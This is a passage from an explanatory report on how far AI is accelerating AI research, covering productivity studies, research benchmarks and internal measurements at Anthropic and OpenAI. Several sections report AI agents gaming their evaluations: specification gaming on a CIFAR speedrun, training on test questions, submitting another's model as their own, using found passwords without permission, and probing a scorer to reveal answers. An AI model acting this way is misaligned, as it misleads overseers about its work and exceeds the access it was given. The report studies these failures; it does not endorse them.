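He and colleagues also looked for an extra gain among AI users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found none. Such a gain would be expected if each better model quickly made programmers faster. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

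### What the measures capture

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants and programmers' productivity. A single study typically uses five. Line counts can rise even when work slows down. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish. Counts of finished tasks or pull requests depend on how people divide up their work. Measuring the time saved on a fixed task avoids both problems but misses any benefit from choosing different work.

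The value of the work is closest to what matters for AI research but hardest to observe. In an example from METR (2026), a document takes an hour to write with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who spends four hours on each task produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

| Comparison | Calculation | Uplift |
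|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Time to do the new day's work | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two figures for anyone who divides their time sensibly.

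When people estimate how much AI speeds them up, they are probably thinking of their new work, where the speedup is largest. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Some of the new work is worth doing only because AI has made it quick. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 59% of respondents said their week's tasks had produced experiments and learning without tangible value so far.

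Self-reports also run high because programmers can't compare the same week of work with and without AI. Some programmers in the 2025 trial found work with AI less tiring, which is easy to mistake for working faster. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

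Work logs don't depend on people's memories, but they still include tasks that people would not have done without AI. METR (2026) analysed Claude Code logs from seven of its staff and estimated that they finished the logged tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the share of days on which a contributor merged more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Both groups treat their figures as upper limits, since people would have done less work, or done it differently, without AI.

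### From faster coding to faster AI research

None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and most concern ordinary software. AI researchers write a lot of new code for single experiments, and AI seems to help most with this kind of code. But they also maintain large training systems, which are probably more like the mature projects METR studied.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, describes how to estimate gains in research output from gains in code output. In the simplest economic model, research output rises with the square root of code output if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Kwa also cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55 when the amount of computing hardware stays the same. The table applies both formulas to the two company studies,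 treating pull requests as code, and to the eightfold rise in merged code per person that Anthropic reported.

| Source of the code figure | Rise in code | Researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| He and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Anthropic, adjusted for wordier AI code | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, unadjusted | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

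The adjustment in the third row assumes that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial.

The formula allows larger gains than Amdahl's law, under which someone who spends half their time coding can at most double their output. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, useful code could at most double too. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers can partly replace other work with code, such as by running a quick simulation instead of thinking a problem through, or that much of the new code is of little use. Kwa favours the first explanation and estimates that researchers' output rises about 2.5-fold, but accepts that wordy or barely useful code could bring the gain below twofold. The second explanation is also plausible, given the evidence that ordinary programmers often use AI for work they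 would otherwise have skipped.

These conversions assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the bottom row would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and the pace of research from 1.8 to 1.9.

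## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

Those conversions treat coding as the part of research that AI speeds up most. An AI that could also choose the experiments and interpret the results would remove much of the limit set by Amdahl's law. Researchers have tested whether AI can do this with tasks that range from making a given program faster to answering an open question. AI now outperforms skilled people on many tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, but it has done much worse when it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

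### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The program trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast on average. Clark lists later speedups of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

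Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real gain in training speed, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting program is. A program that uses 1% of a processor's capacity can be made up to 100 times as fast, but companies have good reason to tune the code for their most expensive training runs, so that code probably has far less room for improvement. The improvement from one Claude model to the next on the same program is better evidence. The human figure also covers only one day's work, and a person with a week would presumably get further.

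*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test that left much less room for improvement. Models tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy faster than the record of 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record, so the testers gave them an older program that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 beat the record, but it also stood out for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

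### Turning a base model into an assistant

Post-training turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a small base model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test, using any training method. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had post-trained and released.

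*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives results for newer agents on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Base model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0% | 47% | 94% | 84% |
| School mathematics | 21% | 52% | 75% | 82% |
| Programming | 6% | 29% | 56% | 70% |
| Health conversations | 0% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| General chat | 0.4% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
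| Weighted average of seven tests | 4.5% | 31% | 36% | 45% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, and Opus 4.8 closed 65%. Each side had an advantage. The agents were limited to one chip for ten hours, and the developer could use far more. But the agents trained a separate copy of the model for each test, and raising one known score is easier than making a single model that is a good general assistant.

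Some agents also cheated. *PostTrainBench* reports that they trained on the test questions, submitted the developer's finished model as their own work, or used passwords they had found to generate training data without permission. A company that let such agents improve its models would have to check that each higher score came from a better model.

Scores on tests of this kind go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, and argues that an older model's result says little about a newer one. The same caution applies to every failure in this field, including those on more open-ended tasks.

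### A research problem with a score

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 left much more to the agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set them a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker than the model itself. People may one day face this problem with AI that surpasses them. In the experiment, a small model judged which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn from those judgements. The score was

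share of gap closed = (result − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best score − weak teacher's score)

where the best score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%. Closing 23% of the gap would then mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They proposed and tested their own methods, shared their findings on a forum, and closed 97% of the gap.

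The human comparison is weak because two people adjusting known methods for a week is far from the best that people could do. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues admit that this let them use the final test for practice. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

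Results on other data are therefore more informative than the 97%. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. A second method worked on the mathematics but not the programming. The researchers then took a method that had closed 78% of the gap and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which could easily be chance, and they suspect that they set the method up badly. One attempt with one method isn't conclusive, but it fits the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that results on small models are a poor guide to large ones.

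People also chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and scored lower. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can optimize without gaming. The project shows that agents can propose, test and revise ideas once such a measure exists. Designing the measure is itself research, though, and people had to keep fixing the one used here.

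### Research taste

Taste in choosing experiments matters more when each one uses a lot of computing power. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need it if they can try enough different ideas and keep whatever works. That is plausible when a training run takes under two hours, as theirs did. A company can't try everything at full scale, so choosing better experiments is one of the few ways it can learn more from a fixed stock of chips.

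Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on its own researchers' work. In sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

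The 64% is less impressive than it sounds because the sample included only moments when the researcher had gone astray. In the other 36% of these moments, Mythos Preview failed to improve on a step that had turned out badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to research in general, a model would match its researcher only if the researcher went astray in about 68% of moments. Researchers who can recognise a good suggestion could still benefit from asking for one. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that judgement is improving, though each figure could be off by eight or nine points because the sample had only 129 moments.

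*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five cheap experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. It did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all the experiments, regardless of rank.

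AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but AI reviewers rated only 73 of those 194 as going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, all eight agents and teams built on the four larger models wrote down the same experiment first.

The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than always taking the experiment the model had written first. The models' predictions were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the experimental plans.

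Poor ranking does limited harm at this scale. If a laboratory ran all 415 experiments, 47% would be worthwhile, so even perfect selection would only about double its yield per experiment. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one chip. If each needed a month on thousands of chips, nobody could afford to run them all, and what a laboratory learned would depend on the ranking.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. They scored how many of the human papers' ideas also appeared in the proposals, relative to how well the human papers matched one another. The agents reached 18% of the human level. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches, and making the group of agents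 up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

Agreement with people is a questionable measure of taste, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count against the agent. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so these were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed. However, the study used mainly small, cheap models, and its results may not apply to the strongest ones.

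Experts disagree about research taste too, which makes it hard to test and even harder to train models on. Anthropic built *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Even after keeping only the pairs with high agreement, it estimated that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A company could train a model to match such answers. But according to a comment in the discussion of *TASTE*, nobody knows how well this would carry over to other research that is hard to check, and models would probably already be much stronger if it were easy.

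### Whole papers and unpublished questions

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, carries out every stage of a research project, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference, where the reviewers didn't know which papers came from AI. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Nature published an account of the system in 2026.

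This showed that an automated system could sometimes produce a paper good enough for a workshop, which has a lower standard than the main conference. Peer review is also an unreliable test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the papers that the first accepted. Since AI can write papers cheaply, a developer could also submit many and publicise only those accepted.

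Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They take the main question from a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an AI agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One asked how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables has changed from what the model normally receives.

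Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and further credit for experiments. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went well. The agents fixed faulty equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and reproduced their results without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

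The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, rejected each after weak tests, and argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

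The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, its next one was more limited and less interesting.

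To test whether their software had caused the earlier agent's failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent used data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have favoured their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that a runaway is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it will repeat the evaluations regularly, but no repeat on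 the models of autumn 2026 seems to have appeared.

Other tests from that autumn, judged by AI, found similar weaknesses. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty and generality, and rated them at workshop level or below. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main finding partly predictable from how the agent had designed the study.

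*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports on a test called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 resulting papers. Only 21 met every criterion for research integrity, such as reporting numbers that matched the recorded output, and none met all the criteria for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so some published human papers might fail too.

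### What the proofs of autumn 2026 add

It has become hard to maintain Clark's claim from earlier in 2026 that AI could probably not yet invent radically new ideas. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, describes the result and its computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

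On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

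This is first-rate research, and it shows that AI can do more than recombine known methods on routine problems. It also makes the failures in the shadow evaluations harder to attribute to a general lack of creativity, although the systems that produced the proofs were newer and probably much stronger than Opus 4.8.

But the AI had two advantages in mathematics that it often lacks in AI research. People had already chosen the problems and knew that the answers mattered, and a proof checker rejects every faulty step, however persuasive. The tables agent concluded from six failed attempts that no solution existed. Lean would have rejected that conclusion unless the agent proved it.

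Some AI research, such as speeding up the code that runs on a chip, can be checked almost as well as a proof. A new training method can be judged by the model's error, but each measurement requires a training run, and a small run can mislead. An agent can attempt a proof thousands of times and keep the attempt that passes, but no company could afford thousands of full-scale training runs to find a method that works. There is no agreed measure of whether a finished model is helpful and honest, or of whether a line of research deserves another year.

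A great mathematical result also need not improve AI. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). It takes very slightly fewer steps than the standard method's n log n, a saving so small that it may never speed up a real program. A theory that could predict from small models how a training method would behave on large ones would be far more useful, since it would replace expensive experiments with calculation. If such a theory exists, AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might help to find it.

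AI reviewers might provide the missing check for more open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive rapid progress, because companies could use its judgments to train agents. Their own AI reviewers rightly rejected every draft of both papers. But neither paper was good, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

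How much AI speeds up AI research depends on how much of the work can be checked easily and reliably. If AI did all of that work instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 3.3 times as fast if the share were 70% and 20 times as fast if it were 95%. Clark and Anthropic expect the share to be high because they think most progress comes from incremental work rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests a lower share, since most of the gains they measured depended on large and expensive runs. Nobody has measured the share, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended.

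## What records from inside AI companies show

Only the companies know how much of their research people still do themselves and how much faster the rest now gets done. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on both in 2026. Anthropic released counts of code and a staff poll around the middle of the year, and both companies published more detailed measurements in September. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

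### Code counts and staff polls

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

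In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This increase suggests that 80% is too low an estimate of the share written by AI. If people had written the other 20% by hand, they would have been writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, when they had little AI help. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic explains that its tracing has gaps and that the other 20% includes code generated by other programs.

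The eightfold rise overstates the gain in productivity, as the company warns, so in March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude the extra, less valuable work that inflates many self-reports. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

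In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of automating research, but only because of other evidence.

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, and the mix of tasks changes as staff learn what to hand over. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years of work.

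### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, divides the making of a model into 378 kinds of task. Each month the company rates how much of each task Claude does, on a scale from no AI to full automation. Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. Globaia, a group that charts data on AI, gives the share of work that Claude led in 2026:

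| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

In August 2025, AI only assisted with most of the work. A year later, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of it, but no part was fully automated.

Claude also produces the ratings. They matched a staff member's rating exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched exactly 35% of the time. This is weaker support for Claude's ratings than it appears, because when people spread their ratings over several levels, a rater that always chose the most common level would match them more often than they matched one another.

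The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time and the tasks Claude leads now take no time, then by Amdahl's law research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together, or from research that nobody attempted before.

### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) focuses on how much the company's researchers use coding agents. Fortune (2026) called it "an unusually granular picture" of automated research inside a leading company. At the start of the year, the median researcher by usage relied on agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those amounts would come to at least $150,000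 and $1.75 million. These figures use customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower.

Agents now run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night. Before June, they ran for less time in total than humans worked. This ratio measures only running time, so hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as hours spent solving the problem.

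Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power also grew significantly over that period. OpenAI says its agents have reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once.

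Google has published a nine-minute time horizon for AI on its own staff's work. This figure measures what AI can do, not how much faster the company's research has become.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to list its shares, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and took no payment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mainly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

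The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use, along with test scores for models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't ask to try those models and Anthropic didn't offer.

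Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To put unreleased and public models on one timeline, they used the date when most staff gained access. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, with fewer unreleased models | About 1.7 |
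| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row allows for different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. If many questions are just slightly too hard for an older model, a slightly better model can solve many of them at once, which makes the improvement look large. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the test scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one.

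The 1.4 for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have fallen behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, in which case part of its acceleration came from catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would make the industry's past progress look faster than it was. Globaia sets out both explanations, and METR did not choose between them.

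The estimated change in pace also depends on the chosen turning point. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it calculated the change from two different starting points, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Starting the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.86 times the old pace, while starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 4.28 times. The second calculation treated a two-month jump as an annual rate. METR's estimate is much less fragile because it covers more models and a longer period, but it still depends on fitting one trend line with a single bend.

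METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence it could not publish, and its team was not unanimous. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR first checked Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the change. Public figures support this. On Epoch AI's index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If the two versions of the index have similar scales, gaining an extra 14 points a year from compute alone would require training runs to multiply their previous annual growth factor by 8.6.

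Other causes are harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

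If progress has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. With METR's lowest and highest figures for overall progress, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, the same share gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

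The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, in which one threshold applies when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic says in its share-listing document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic already has. However, METR compares today's pace with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. This tends to make its ratio too low for judging the threshold, though the ratio could be too high if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period.

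Anthropic's public Risk Report in August had given a lower figure, saying that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

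In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why staff can speed up far more than research

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the pace of overall progress might only have doubled, because labour is only one of the inputs.

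Cotra estimates how large a gain in labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If each used to contribute half and only the methods have sped up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. She allows for two to three times. Improving methods requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staff must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. She settles on a gain of about tenfold, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

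Others have made the same conversion with very different results.

| Source | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| Cotra | About 10 |
| Anthropic | About 40 |

Kwa made his estimate in July and thought progress might reach that point within about a year. Anthropic had written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. The gain in the poll was fourfold, so by that estimate doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 40-fold. The AI safety group Redwood Research disputes this, arguing in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* that a 40-fold speed-up would much more than double progress.

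If Kwa's conversion is right and the March poll was accurate, progress had already more than doubled by the spring. If Anthropic's conversion is right, even the 12 times that staff reported in October is far too low for progress to have doubled. Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold estimate is close to the Slack result, but the match adds little support to METR's estimate, since other reasonable conversions would not have come close to matching.

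### Current uplift against the threshold

Progress can double even if the loop cannot sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a gain in research productivity of about 15% for each point on the capabilities index, assuming returns to research effort of 1. Anthropic's March poll implied a gain of only about 9% per point. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the Anthropic assessment.

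The October poll gives newer figures for this calculation. Staff estimated their own speed-up at 12, three times the March estimate of 4. The index gained about 17 points over those seven months, at a rate of 29 points a year, so each point made staff about 6.5% more productive. The loop would then have a bit less than half the strength it needs. Cotra's tenfold gain works out to about 8% a point if all of it came in the past year, when the index rose 29 points. That would reach the threshold only if returns to research effort were about 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models.

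These results are rough, since the two polls used different questions and Anthropic's index may have a different scale from Epoch AI's. They also overstate the loop's strength by counting a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research. So the published figures suggest that Anthropic's loop is still below the threshold, even though they include some of the most generous estimates of uplift.

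A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose it has 43% of the strength needed for a runaway, and the number of researchers keeps growing as before. Each improvement in software makes researchers more productive, which brings a further improvement 43% as large, then another 43% as large as that. Software progress would settle at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.43), or about 1.75, times the pace from staff growth alone. Fermi's reactor behaved the same way before the last control rod came out far enough. METR's doubling could therefore occur with a loop well below the threshold.

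Better answers require data that only the companies hold. The companies would have to measure how much more the same researchers achieve with each new model, how much computing power their experiments use, and how far software improves when the supply of chips stays fixed. The last is the hardest to measure, because no leading company has stopped adding chips.

### Where the bottleneck has moved

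To ease a bottleneck in code review, Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change first, which saves human reviewers some work. In a retrospective test, this automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website and missed the rest. Staff also have more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so choosing among them takes up more of their attention.

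Researchers at OpenAI need less help from one another with technical problems. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents are doing more of nearly every kind of research work, but high-level planning is still a tiny share of their output. Likewise, in Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, AI already leads in writing code and launching runs, but people still decide what to work on and how to allocate computing power.

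In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after finding that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips devoted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but experiments on other models grew enough to make up for about 85% of the drop. If researchers had been short of ideas or time, more of the chips would have sat idle. This suggests that computing power was the scarcer resource, although one week at one company can't show how much the shortage slows research.

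METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of further acceleration significant. It also acknowledged that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it might be missing some. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. The redaction makes the conclusion hard to weigh against the public evidence that experiments constrain research.

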